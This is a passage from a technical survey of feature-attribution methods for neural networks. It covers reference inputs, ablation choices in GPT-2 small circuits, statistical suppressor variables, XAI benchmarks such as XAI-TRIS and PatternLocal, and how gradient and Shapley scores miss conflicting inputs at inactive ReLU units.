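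Given an input of zeros, this copy of the network outputs zero for regression and equal probabilities for all classes for classification. The scores for the features and biases must then account for everything the real network does beyond that neutral result. Another advantage of zeros is that they add nothing to any weighted sum. A nonzero reference value still feeds into the network's calculations and may mask its own effect.

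The network for the saturating sum computes 1 − h, with the hidden unit h = ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂). Using the copy without biases moves the credit from this hidden feature to the output bias, even though the reference input stays the same. With the biases in place, h is 1 at the reference (0, 0) and 0 at (1, 1), so it contributes −1·(0 − 1) = +1 to the output. Without the biases, the reference value of h is also 0, so h contributes nothing and the output bias of 1 accounts for the result.

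Dejl and colleagues acknowledge that zero often lies outside the range of real data, so a mean or median may be a more appropriate reference. For categorical inputs, they consider zero reasonable but also allow the most common category or a base category from the field. Their theorem that CAFE can avoid understating conflicts inside ReLU units applies only when the reference is zero.

### Learned references

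Other methods compute the reference. *GANMEX* (2020) used a generative network to produce reference images for comparing one class with another. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2021) usually started from the mean of each feature, or from black pixels for handwritten digits, and adjusted the values to make its explanations more concise.

Choi and colleagues fit a separate reference to each image. They first change the network's weights by one step that makes it worse at classifying the image. Then they alter the image slightly until the original network responds to it much as the changed network responds to the unaltered image, and they use the altered image as the reference. They wanted the network's confidence to rise steadily along the path from reference to image, and measured this with a rank correlation, where 1 means the confidence never falls. Across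 six image classifiers, the average correlation was between 0.89 and 0.99 for their method, compared with 0.28 to 0.88 for ordinary integrated gradients.

That property is useful for explaining why a network chose a class, but it may be unhelpful for finding suppressors. In a linear model, if we reach the reference by moving every feature in the direction that lowers the output, every contribution is positive and none cancel each other. For the pre-activation of the heart-attack unit, such a reference would have milder chest pain and stronger worsening pain than the actual patient. The procedure of Choi and colleagues is more complicated because it matches the network's outputs for all classes, but it tends to have a similar effect.

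### Replacement values inside a network

Researchers who ablate a network component also choose a reference, even if they don't call it one. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) lists the common choices. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zero, mean ablation with its average over a set of inputs, and resample ablation with its output on another input drawn at random.

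*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of reasoning models, separates a component's output into its average and its deviation from that average on the current input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation, so the two methods can give effects with opposite signs. Suppose a component raises the score of the right answer by 3 on average but by only 2 on the current input. Zero ablation lowers the score by 2, which makes the component appear to help, while mean ablation raises the score by 1, which makes it appear to suppress the answer.

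Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, compared the two methods in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Each prompt names two people, say Alice and Bob, then has Alice give something to someone, so the model should continue with "Bob". Erramilli removed groups of attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text, and measured the margin by which the model scored the right name above the wrong one. "Name Movers" promote the right name, and "Negative Name Movers" suppress names that other heads are copying. The table gives the change in the margin, averaged over eight types of prompt. The zero-ablation figure for the Name Movers follows from the other effects Erramilli reports.

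| Heads removed | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Name Movers | −0.304 | +0.115 |
| Negative Name Movers | +2.270 | +2.335 |
| Both groups | +0.136 | +0.769 |

The Name Movers appear to support the right name under mean ablation but oppose it under zero ablation, though a change of 0.115 is small. The Negative Name Movers oppose it under both.

Applying the definition of counteraction to these averages shows that the Negative Name Movers counteract the Name Movers with a ratio of about −1.06 for mean ablation and −1.49 for zero ablation. In the other direction, the ratio is about −0.69 for mean ablation but +0.18 for zero ablation. The two groups are therefore in conflict for both replacement values, but the counteraction is mutual only for mean ablation. The magnitude of the conflict is about 2.13 for mean ablation and 1.57 for zero ablation.

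Such reversals do not always happen. *Beyond Importance* (2026) studied factual recall in GPT-2 small and found that switching from zero to mean ablation changed the size of its main contrast but not the sign. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) repeated their experiments on language-model circuits with mean ablation instead of zero ablation, and their conclusions held.

Testing heads in combination can also make results depend less on the reference input. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) compared methods for finding GPT-2 small's backup heads, which take over when other heads fail. It scored each method by the chance that it ranks a real backup head above a non-backup head, where guessing gives 0.5. Removing heads one at a time scored 0.603 when they were replaced with zeros, 0.691 with resampled values and 0.753 with means. A ranking that tested heads in combination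 scored between 0.941 and 0.974 with every replacement value.

Li and Janson also propose a learned value. They argue that ablation can do damage in two ways, by deleting information about the input and by inserting a value that misleads the rest of the network. To limit the second kind of damage, they search for the constant that changes the model's predictions least. On the same name task, the loss from this optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation for the median component, and 33.0% of the loss from mean ablation. They attribute all of the remaining loss from zero and mean ablation to misleading values. Their score measures how far the predictions move from the original ones, regardless of direction, so it can show that a component matters but not whether it supports or suppresses an answer.

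### Is suppression only a convention?

Although a change of reference can reverse the roles, the definition gives a single answer once someone has fixed the unit, the input and the reference, and anyone can check that answer by running the network. Changing the reference changes the question. Asking why this patient's score is no higher than a healthy patient's is different from asking why it is no higher than a severely ill patient's, so worsening pain can be the suppressor in one answer and chest pain in the other without contradiction. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) makes a similar point about swapping activations between inputs and removing parts of the weights. It treats the two kinds of experiment as measurements of different quantities, so a disagreement between them need not be an error.

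The objection is a reason not to call a feature "a suppressor" without naming the reference. It is weaker when a finding holds for many reasonable references, as it does in the heart-attack unit for every reference with sufficiently mild symptoms.

A harder problem is that the test may give a definite answer about an input that could never occur. The test mixes actual and reference values, so two realistic patients can produce an unrealistic one. Replacing the chest pain value in (1, 1) with the healthy reference value gives (0, 1), a patient who has no chest pain but has pain that gets worse with breathing. The unit still returns a number for this patient, but training may have done nothing to make that number sensible.

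## Suppressor variables in statistics

In statistics, "suppressor" has an older meaning that overlaps only partly with counteraction. A suppressor variable is uncorrelated with the target of a prediction, but it improves the prediction because it correlates with other predictors and suppresses the part of them that is irrelevant to the target. The idea comes from psychology. According to *Suppression situations in psychological research* (1991), Horst noticed this effect in 1941 and named the variables after it.

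Later authors widened the term. *Role of Suppressor Variables in Primary Prevention Obesity Research* lists three types. Classical suppression is the case Horst described. In negative suppression, a variable's regression weight has the opposite sign from its correlation with the target. In reciprocal suppression, which Conger identified in 1974, two predictors both correlate positively with the target but negatively with each other. In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) point out that the definitions in this literature partly contradict one another and that some make sense only for linear models. The dispute over importance scores mostly concerns the classical type.

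### Noise that a model can subtract

Suppose a model has to predict z, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability, from two measurements:

x₁ = z + η and x₂ = η

Here η is random noise with a mean of zero, independent of z. The second measurement contains only noise, so predicting z from x₂ alone is no better than guessing. The first contains z, but the noise obscures it. Subtracting x₂ from x₁ gives z exactly. The best linear model therefore gives x₂ a weight of −1, equal in size to the weight of x₁, although x₂ has no relation to z. If η follows the standard normal distribution, the sign of x₁ alone gives the right answer about 84% of the time, and adding x₂ raises this to 100%.

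*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example. The normal level of a disease marker differs between the sexes, but the disease is equally common in both. A model that receives the patient's sex can subtract the right baseline and diagnose the disease more accurately. A clinician who sees that sex influences the model may wrongly conclude that sex is related to the disease.

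The regression formula shows where the weight comes from. For variables scaled to a variance of 1, Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe (2008), in *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon*, give the weight of x₂ as

β₂ = (r_y2 − r₁₂·r_y1) / (1 − r₁₂²)

where r_y1 and r_y2 are the correlations of the two variables with the target, and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. If r_y2 is zero, the weight is −r₁₂·r_y1 / (1 − r₁₂²). This is nonzero whenever x₁ correlates with both the target and x₂.

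### Counteraction on some inputs only

Whether a variable is a suppressor depends on the data, while counteraction depends on the unit, the input and the reference. The table shows the model x₁ − x₂ for z = 1 and a reference of zero.

| η | x₁ | x₂ | Contribution of x₁ | Contribution of x₂ | Output | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | +1.5 | −0.5 | 1 | yes |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 1 | no |
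| −1.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | +1.5 | 1 | yes |

In the first row, the noise has made x₁ too high, and x₂ cancels the excess. In the second, the noise has made x₁ too low, and x₂ makes up the shortfall by pushing in the same direction as x₁. In the third, the noise is so strong that x₁, the informative variable, pushes the output the wrong way. With standard normal noise, the two variables push in opposite directions on about 66% of inputs, but the suppressor variable removes η on every input.

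In the heart-attack unit, by contrast, worsening pain counteracts chest pain at (1, 1), but it is not a classical suppressor variable because it is itself evidence against a heart attack.

### Which scores give suppressor variables importance

Haufe and his colleagues showed in 2014 that the weights of a linear model can highlight suppressor variables. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues worked out how a range of other scores behave, using a more general version of the example in which the noise in x₁ and x₂ has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The best classifier's weight on x₂ is then −c·s₁/s₂ times its weight on x₁. With c = 0.8 and noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5, x₂ gets slightly more weight than x₁, ignoring the sign. This ratio has no upper limit, so a suppressor can remain even when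 only the top-ranked features are kept.

The next table applies several of the scores to the simpler example, with standard normal noise, z = 1 and η = 0.5.

| Score | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients, reference zero | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Standard SHAP | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Conditional SHAP | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Permutation importance | 4 | 2 |
| Pattern | 1 | 0 |
| M-plot | 0.91 | 0 |

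For a linear model, integrated gradients scores each feature by its contribution. SHAP measures how much the expected output changes when a feature's value becomes known, averaged over the possible orders in which the values could be learned. The standard version fills in unknown features from their overall distribution, while the conditional version uses only values that fit the known features. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values across the dataset and measures how much the model's mean squared error rises.

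Pattern, from the 2014 work, replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. The output here is z, which is independent of x₂, so their covariance is zero. An M-plot shows the model's average output among cases with a given value of a feature, and that average is zero for every value of x₂.

Wilming and colleagues also found that three other methods give x₂ nonzero importance. LIME fits a simple linear model near the input and reports its weights. Partial dependence plots average the output over the other features as if they were independent. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the input that reverses the decision. FIRM, which measures how much the M-plot average varies, gives x₂ zero importance.

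They attribute the success of the methods that give x₂ zero to their use of correlations in the training data. But conditional SHAP also uses those correlations and still gives x₂ a small score. Another method uses Shapley values, the averaging scheme behind SHAP, to divide up R², the share of the target's variance that a model explains. It gives x₂ zero if it uses the fitted two-variable model throughout. If it instead fits a new model for every subset of features, it gives x₂ 0.25 in the example, because x₁ alone explains half the variance and both variables together explain all of it.

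### Benchmarks with known answers

The same group tested importance scores on artificial images where they knew which pixels mattered. For the linear benchmark, Wilming and colleagues generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images, each 8 by 8 pixels. A signal that depended on the class appeared in the upper left and lower left corners. A distractor unrelated to the class appeared in the upper left and upper right corners, so a model could use the upper right pixels to remove the distractor from the upper left. Every pixel also contained correlated noise.

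They trained linear classifiers, which were almost always right when the signal was strongest, and compared the importance scores using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen signal pixel ranks above a randomly chosen other pixel. Guessing gives 0.5. LIME and permutation importance levelled off at a median of around 0.6, Pattern and FIRM came close to 1, and SHAP fell in between. Permutation importance gave much less importance to the lower left corner, which contained the signal without the distractor, than to the upper right, which contained only the distractor.

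Pattern had an advantage in this test because the benchmark counts a pixel as important if it contains the signal, and Pattern estimates how strongly the signal is present at each pixel. The other methods' low scores are more informative than Pattern's score, because they show that the problem persists with 64 features and trained classifiers.

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the tests to non-linear problems, with 40,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels in each dataset. The classes depended on T-shaped and L-shaped patterns, in four kinds of problem:

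- In the linear problem, one of the shapes was added to the background at a fixed position.
- In the multiplicative problem, the shape changed the background by multiplication.
- In the moving-shape problem, the shape could appear anywhere and in four orientations.
- In the XOR problem, both shapes appeared in every image, and the class depended on whether they had the same sign or opposite signs.

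Each problem came with three backgrounds: independent noise, smoothed noise and photographs. Smoothing makes nearby pixels correlate, so background pixels become suppressor variables that a network can use to estimate the noise on top of a shape. Clark and colleagues tested 16 scoring methods on a linear model, a fully connected network and a convolutional network.

The importance scores usually matched the shapes less well with smoothed noise than with independent noise. This effect was clearest for moving shapes, when measured by the share of importance inside the shape. No method was best in every case. With smoothed noise, a simple edge-detection filter that ignores the network beat nearly all the methods on the moving-shape and XOR problems.

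Suppressor variables may not explain the whole drop, because Clark and colleagues set the signal's strength separately for each background. For moving shapes, the signal had a weight of 0.575 in the mixture with independent noise but only 0.375 with smoothed noise. In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) avoided this problem on small XOR images by keeping the signal's weight at 0.2 while gradually replacing independent noise with smoothed noise. Every method they compared got worse except their own, PatternLocal.

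### PatternLocal

PatternLocal extends Pattern to non-linear models in three steps:

1. Fit a linear surrogate, a simple stand-in for the model, around the input. LIME is one way to do this.
2. Apply the surrogate to real training examples, giving more influence to those closer to the input.
3. Replace the surrogate's weight for each feature with the feature's covariance with the surrogate's output.

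With the usual penalty, the score for feature j is

aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ)

where ỹ is the surrogate's output, and λ keeps the estimate stable when there are few nearby examples. For the model x₁ − x₂, ỹ equals z. Without the penalty or the weighting by distance, the scores are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

Gjølbye and colleagues illustrate the non-linear case with three features, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, where s₁, s₂ and d are independent. The target is the sign of s₁·s₂, a form of XOR, and the best model recovers this product as (x₁ − x₃)·(x₂ + x₃). At s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1, the gradients of the product are 1, 2 and 1, so x₃ appears as important as x₁. PatternLocal's scores are proportional to 1, 2 and 0.

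The derivation of this zero uses the covariances of the whole dataset, but giving nearby examples more influence changes those covariances. If s₁, s₂ and d all have variance 1 and an example's influence falls off with distance as a normal curve of standard deviation 1, x₃'s score is still about 18% of x₂'s, down from 50% for the gradient. With a very narrow neighbourhood, the ratio returns to 50%. PatternLocal therefore needs a neighbourhood wide enough to show how the features vary together, but narrow enough for the linear surrogate to fit.

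On the larger XAI-TRIS images, PatternLocal outperformed all other methods on the XOR and moving-shape problems, except that edge filters matched or beat it for moving shapes on smoothed noise. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned each method's settings by comparing its scores with the correct answers on validation images, which are not available when explaining a real model. Tuning could also have helped PatternLocal more than methods such as DeepLIFT, which had no settings to tune.

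The results were less favourable on brain scans with artificial lesions. The table shows two error measures: the distance between the importance map and the lesions, and the share of importance outside them. "Top regions" includes only importance above 0.9, out of a maximum of 1.

| Method | Distance, all regions | Distance, top regions | Share outside, all regions | Share outside, top regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
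| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 | 0.969 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 | 0.971 | 0.976 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 | 0.894 | 0.538 |

PatternLocal has the smallest distance only for the top regions. Even there, integrated gradients puts less of its importance outside the lesions on average, though its results vary greatly between images. PatternLocal and LIME scored whole patches of the scan instead of single pixels, which limited how closely their scores could match a lesion's shape. PatternLocal improves on LIME by every measure in the table, but these results do not show that it generally produces fewer false positives than other methods.

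### The dispute over false positives

Calling the importance of x₂ a false positive assumes that a feature must be related to the target to count as important. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) defend this assumption in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. They point out that people use importance scores to check whether a model relies on sensible evidence, to find out what is related to a disease, and to decide what to change. They argue that all these uses require an important feature to have a statistical association with the target. Many popular scores also highlight suppressor variables, so Haufe and colleagues conclude that these scores cannot reliably serve such purposes.

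The opposing argument is that a score should describe the model, and the model x₁ − x₂ does depend on x₂. With z = 1 and η = 0.5, replacing x₂ with zero changes the output from 1 to 1.5. A score of zero would hide this dependence, so by this standard the nonzero score is correct.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, support this premise for some purposes, although they do not discuss suppressor variables. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, then changed each applicant's highest-ranked features to their average values. The predicted risk fell much further when they ranked the features by standard SHAP than by conditional SHAP. In a second experiment, they used gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 genes because it shares credit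 among correlated features. They conclude that the right choice depends on whether someone wants to understand the model or the process behind the data. Conditional SHAP can still give importance to a suppressor variable, so it does not meet the requirement of Haufe and colleagues.

Part of the disagreement is about what it means for a model to use a feature. Haufe and colleagues note that a model can subtract a suppressor variable so completely that its output is independent of that variable. In the example, if η changes, x₁ and x₂ change together and the output stays the same. But if a broken sensor changes only the recorded value of x₂, the output changes. The model therefore depends on the correct value of x₂, even though its output does not vary with x₂ in normal use.

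Requiring an association with the target also has a weakness. When the output is the XOR of two inputs and all input combinations are equally common, neither input alone is associated with the output, so both would count as unimportant under this requirement. The same is true of the XOR images in XAI-TRIS, where each shape has a positive sign as often as a negative one in both classes, so none of its pixels is individually associated with the class. Clark and colleagues count those pixels as important because the task was built around them. In the three-feature example of Gjølbye and colleagues, x₁ and x₂ are individually just as unrelated to the target as x₃, so singling out x₃ requires knowing how the data were generated.

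Martin and Haufe acknowledge that examining features one at a time is not enough, and they propose using causal knowledge. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Both diabetes and carbohydrates raise blood glucose. If the glucose reading is high, a large breakfast makes diabetes less likely, because it could explain the reading. Conditional Shapley values therefore make carbohydrates appear to protect against diabetes. Their method instead treats the glucose level as if someone had set it from outside. The level would then carry no information about diabetes or breakfast, so carbohydrates get a score of zero. This requires a diagram of what causes what, and data alone are generally not enough to draw one.

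The two views suit different tasks. Scores that describe the model are useful for removing unneeded inputs, predicting the effect of a faulty sensor, or telling an applicant what would change a lender's decision. Wilming and colleagues accept that knowing a feature's influence on the output can help with debugging, but they argue that studying a model without its training data is not enough. Scores that describe the data are better for finding markers of a disease. Choosing a treatment also requires causal knowledge, because a marker may be a symptom of the disease rather than a cause. The choice of view can also depend on access to the model. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) estimates importance without that access, so its scores can only describe the data.

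An audit for discrimination needs both kinds of information. A hiring model with a nonzero weight on sex might be using sex to predict performance, or to remove a difference between the sexes that has nothing to do with performance. *Feature salience* (2026) similarly notes that a watermark in an image could receive high importance as a suppressor variable without being a shortcut to the right class.

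Finding counteraction requires a score that describes the model. The pattern gives x₂ a score of zero for the whole dataset, even though x₂ cancels part of x₁ on some inputs. The gradient with respect to x₂ is −1 for every input, so it doesn't distinguish η = 0.5, where the variables conflict, from η = −0.5, where they don't. The signed contributions distinguish the two cases only because this model has no activation function that could hide one side of the conflict.

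## Why common importance scores miss cancelled features

When inputs to a unit oppose each other, the activation function can hide the effect of one side, and most scores based on the unit's output then miss it. The table shows five common scores for the heart-attack unit, f(x) = ReLU(0.9·x₁ − x₂), for the patient with both symptoms. The input x is (1, 1), the reference input r is (0, 0), and z is the pre-activation.

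| Score | Formula for feature i | Chest pain, x₁ | Worsening pain, x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | xᵢ · ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | (xᵢ − rᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(r + α(x − r))/∂xᵢ dα | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT's Rescale rule | wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ) · [f(x) − f(r)] / [z(x) − z(r)] | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Removing one feature at a time | f(x) − f(x without i) | 0 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Shapley value | average change in f when i joins the features already present, over all orders | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0 |

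The output is 0 for both the patient and the reference. Only the Shapley values register both symptoms.

### How the five results arise

Because the unit is inactive, both gradients are 0, and so are their products with the inputs.

Researchers use the same product for activations inside a network. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) scores neurons this way because removing millions of neurons one at a time would take a separate run for each. It derives the product as a linear approximation of removal, which assumes that the slope at the neuron's current activation stays constant as the activation goes to zero. This approximation fails in the heart-attack unit. The slope for worsening pain is 0 at x₂ = 1, so the approximation implies that removing the symptom does nothing. But the output starts to rise once x₂ falls below 0.9, and it reaches 0.9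 when x₂ is 0.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced integrated gradients, which average the gradient along the straight line from the reference to the input and so can pick up changes that happen earlier on the line. In this example there are none. At a fraction α of the way, both symptoms equal α and the pre-activation is −0.1·α, so the unit is off along the whole path. The unit would switch on if chest pain rose first, but on the straight line both symptoms rise together.

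*Null importance* (2026) points out that integrated gradients always gives zero to a feature with no effect on the function, but can also give zero to a feature that has an effect. This can happen when positive and negative gradients along the path cancel, as in x·(1 − x) between 0 and 1. In the heart-attack unit, every gradient on the path is zero, so the score is zero without any cancellation between gradients.

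DeepLIFT's Rescale rule uses finite differences instead of gradients. It multiplies each input's contribution to a unit's pre-activation by the same ratio, the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its pre-activation. Shrikumar and colleagues designed the rule to handle zero gradients, and for the saturating sum min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1) it gives each input 0.5. But for the heart-attack unit the ratio is 0/(−0.1) = 0, so the inputs that contribute +0.9 and −1 both get a score of 0.

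Removing one feature at a time identifies worsening pain as important but misses chest pain. When a unit has joint suppressors, this method misses every feature. For example, all three features of ReLU(x₁ − 2·x₂ − 2·x₃) score 0 at (1, 1, 1), because the output is 0 and removing any one feature leaves it at 0.

Shapley values average each symptom's effect over the two orders in which the symptoms can be added to the reference. If chest pain is added first, it raises the output by 0.9, and worsening pain then lowers it by 0.9. If worsening pain is added first, neither symptom changes the output. The Shapley values are therefore 0.45 for chest pain and −0.45 for worsening pain.

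This averaging shrinks the score of a suppressed feature as the number of suppressors grows. In the three-feature unit, x₁ has an effect only when it comes before both of the others, so the scores are 1/3, −1/6 and −1/6. With nine suppressors that are each sufficient, x₁'s score would be a tenth of its full effect. Calculating Shapley values exactly for n features can require 2ⁿ outputs, so software usually samples orders instead. On networks that classify forest cover, Dejl and colleagues measured 16.3 seconds for this sampling, compared with 4.4 for integrated gradients and 0.2 for gradient times input.

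### Completeness when nothing changes

Completeness is the requirement that the scores add up to the change in output:

s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ = f(x) − f(r)

Integrated gradients, the Rescale rule and Shapley values all satisfy it, but gradient times input does not always. For example, a ReLU unit with a weight of 1 and a bias of −10 outputs 1 when its input is 11, but gradient times input gives that input a score of 11.

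*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that completeness makes the size and sign of a score meaningful, because each score is then a share of the change in output from the reference. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) points out that if the output for the reference is also close to zero, the scores divide the output itself among the features.

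For the patient with both symptoms, the output change is zero, so any two scores that sum to zero are complete, including (0, 0), (0.45, −0.45) and (0.9, −0.9). Completeness rules out one-sided scores such as (0, −0.9), but it doesn't determine how large the opposing scores should be.

A reference that differs from the input in only one feature helps more, because that feature must then account for the whole change. With (1, 0) as the reference, any complete method must assign a score of −0.9 to worsening pain. But choosing that reference requires already suspecting that worsening pain matters.

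### A jump in the scores

Zero scores for inactive units can also make explanations unstable. Dejl and colleagues give the example of ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where x₁ is 1 and x₂ moves from −1.01 to −0.99. The table lists the scores of x₁ and x₂, in that order, for a reference of (0, 0).

| x₂ | Output | Gradient times input, integrated gradients, Rescale | One at a time | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.01 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, −1 | 0.5, −0.5 |
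| −0.99 | 0.01 | 1, −0.99 | 0.01, −0.99 | 0.505, −0.495 |

The output changes by only 0.01, but two strong opposing features appear in the third column. These features oppose each other in both inputs, but the gradient-based scores show this only when the upward push is slightly larger than the downward one.

The jump is this abrupt for integrated gradients and the Rescale rule only because the pre-activation at the reference is exactly zero, where the ReLU switches on. If the unit had a bias of −0.5 and x₂ moved from −0.51 to −0.49, gradient times input would still jump from (0, 0) to (1, −0.49), but the scores from the other two methods would change only from (0, 0) to about (0.02, −0.01). Shrikumar and colleagues gave this kind of continuity as a reason for measuring differences from a reference.

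They saw the effect of such thresholds in a network trained to recognise DNA patterns that two proteins bind to. Gradient times input rose suddenly once a stretch of DNA matched a pattern closely enough, then barely changed as the match improved, so it could give weak matches too much importance. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025), a collection of small tests for importance scores, includes a test for this kind of instability and uses ReLU(x − 100) as an example.

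### Scores without signs

Some conflicts are lost after the scores are calculated, when people discard the signs. If worsening pain is mild, with x₂ = 0.5, the heart-attack unit outputs 0.4 and the gradient-based scores are 0.9 and −0.5. A chart of their absolute values would show two important symptoms but not that one opposes the other.

*Kernelized Parameter Sensitivity Atlases for Amortized Conditional Interpretability* (2026) ranks features of a protein model by the absolute value of gradient times activation, summed over sequence positions. Taking absolute values before summing prevents opposite effects at different positions from cancelling, but the ranking then can't distinguish supporting features from suppressing ones. This fits the paper's test, which measures the size of the effect of setting the selected features to zero, but not its direction.

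The study of cultural understanding keeps the sign of each score but assigns each neuron its highest score across all positions in a text. A neuron that scores 1 at one position and −5 at another gets 1, which omits its larger, suppressing effect.

*What is Missing?* (2026) notes that features that inhibit a unit get negative scores, so the sign is needed to recognise them. It also warns that scores can be noisy and that a negative score alone does not prove that a unit responds to the absence of something.

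Guided backpropagation works backwards from the output as an ordinary gradient does, but at every ReLU it sets the signal to zero if the signal is negative or the unit was inactive. Suppose x₂ = 0.5 were the output of an earlier ReLU unit. The ordinary gradient passes −1 back to that unit, while guided backpropagation passes back 0, so the inputs behind worsening pain get no importance through this route. Shrikumar and colleagues tested how well different scores could choose pixels to erase to turn one handwritten digit into another. Guided backpropagation did poorly, which they thought might be due to the missing negative gradients.

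### Hidden and underreported conflicts

Dejl and colleagues define what it means for a score to miss a conflict. Let C' be a group of features that one or more other groups counteract in minimal conflicts. The conflicts are hidden if either of two things is true:

- The total score of C' is zero.
- The total score of some group that counteracts C' does not have the opposite sign.

A method underreports them if it gets the signs wrong in this way, or if the total score of C' is smaller in absolute value than the largest magnitude among the conflicts. A method that hides a conflict therefore also underreports it. A method has local conflict awareness for a class of networks if it never underreports a minimal conflict at an individual unit.

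In the heart-attack unit, the conflict has a magnitude of 0.9 at (1, 1) and 0.5 at (1, 0.5). The next table shows the scores from each definition at both inputs, again with chest pain's score first.

| Score | Scores at (1, 1) | Conflict | Scores at (1, 0.5) | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients, Rescale | 0, 0 | hidden | 0.9, −0.5 | fully reported |
| One at a time | 0, −0.9 | hidden | 0.4, −0.5 | underreported |
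| Shapley | 0.45, −0.45 | underreported | 0.65, −0.25 | fully reported |

The gradient-based scores fail when the suppressor reduces the unit's output to zero, but not when it only weakens the output. The Shapley values have the right signs for both patients but give chest pain only half the required score at (1, 1).

This standard rules out scores that are too small but not scores that are too large. At (1, 1), scores of 9 and −9 would pass, although neither symptom can change the output by more than 0.9. A method can therefore satisfy local conflict awareness and still give inaccurate scores.

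Conflicts between the inputs of a whole network can be impossible to report with one number per feature. Dejl and colleagues use the example of XNOR, which is 1 when two binary inputs are equal and 0 otherwise. One network for it computes

1 − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

The output is 1 at both (0, 0) and (1, 1), but removing either input alone from (1, 1) lowers it to 0. Each input therefore counteracts the other. The gradient-based scores are all zero. The Shapley values are also zero, because each input lowers the output by 1 when added first and raises it by 1 when added second. One-at-a-time removal gives each input a score of +1, as if they worked together.

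The two inputs are interchangeable, so any method that treats them alike must give them equal scores, which cannot have opposite signs. Dejl and colleagues accept that it is unrealistic to expect single scores to capture every such conflict, so local conflict awareness concerns only individual units.

They also measured the error of common scores in networks built to contain cancellations. Each continuous feature xᵢ with weight wᵢ had a binary partner that cancelled it when switched on. They took the correct scores for a cancelled pair to be wᵢ·xᵢ for the feature and −wᵢ·xᵢ for its partner. The table shows the root-mean-square error. Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values by fitting a linear model to altered inputs.

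| Score | 2 continuous features | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients, Rescale | 3.31 | 1.14 | 0.50 |
| Shapley values from sampled orders | 1.59 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Kernel SHAP | 1.81 | 3.24 | 2.84 |

The chance of cancellation fell from 30% to 5% and 1% as the number of features grew, so the columns are not directly comparable. Within each column, sampled Shapley values have about half the error of the gradient-based scores. This is because Shapley values give each side half of the cancelled effect, as in the heart-attack unit, while the gradient-based scores give neither side any of it. With 100 or more features, Kernel SHAP did worse than the gradient-based scores.

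The results of this comparison depend partly on which answers were chosen as correct. Those answers are based on the assumption that the continuous feature acts first and its partner then cancels it, so the half share from a Shapley value counts as an error by design. Lee and colleagues include a similar test, in which categorical features cancel continuous ones.

### How many units are in conflict

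Hidden conflicts also occur in networks trained on real data. Dejl and colleagues examined part of a network that predicts whether intensive-care patients will die within 30 days. One hidden unit raises the predicted risk when a patient's blood oxygen is low, but old age and a planned admission can counteract this. That is medically reasonable, because older people can have lower normal oxygen levels. For one patient, age and a planned admission kept the unit inactive, and all the gradient-based scores except SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, gave low oxygen zero importance.

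To estimate how common this is, they examined networks trained on seven tabular datasets. They report that on average 49% of units were in conflict in their multilayer perceptrons (ordinary fully connected networks) and 30% in their FT-Transformers, which adapt the transformer design to tables. The averages ranged from 31% to 80% across the multilayer perceptrons and from 24% to 37% across the FT-Transformers.

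They counted inactive units with non-zero inputs. For ReLU units, this gives an upper bound on the share that are both inactive and in conflict, because it also includes units whose inputs all push down and so don't conflict, such as the heart-attack unit for a patient with x = (0, 1). It is not an upper bound on all conflicts, because it leaves out active units, which can also have conflicting inputs.

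The bound may be fairly tight for units with many inputs. With a reference of zero and biases counted as features, a single upward push is enough to put an inactive ReLU unit in conflict. If units have ten non-zero inputs, each equally likely to push up or down, and half of these units are inactive, only about one inactive unit in 500 would have no upward push. Trained weights are not random, but the calculation suggests that the count mostly measures how often units are inactive.

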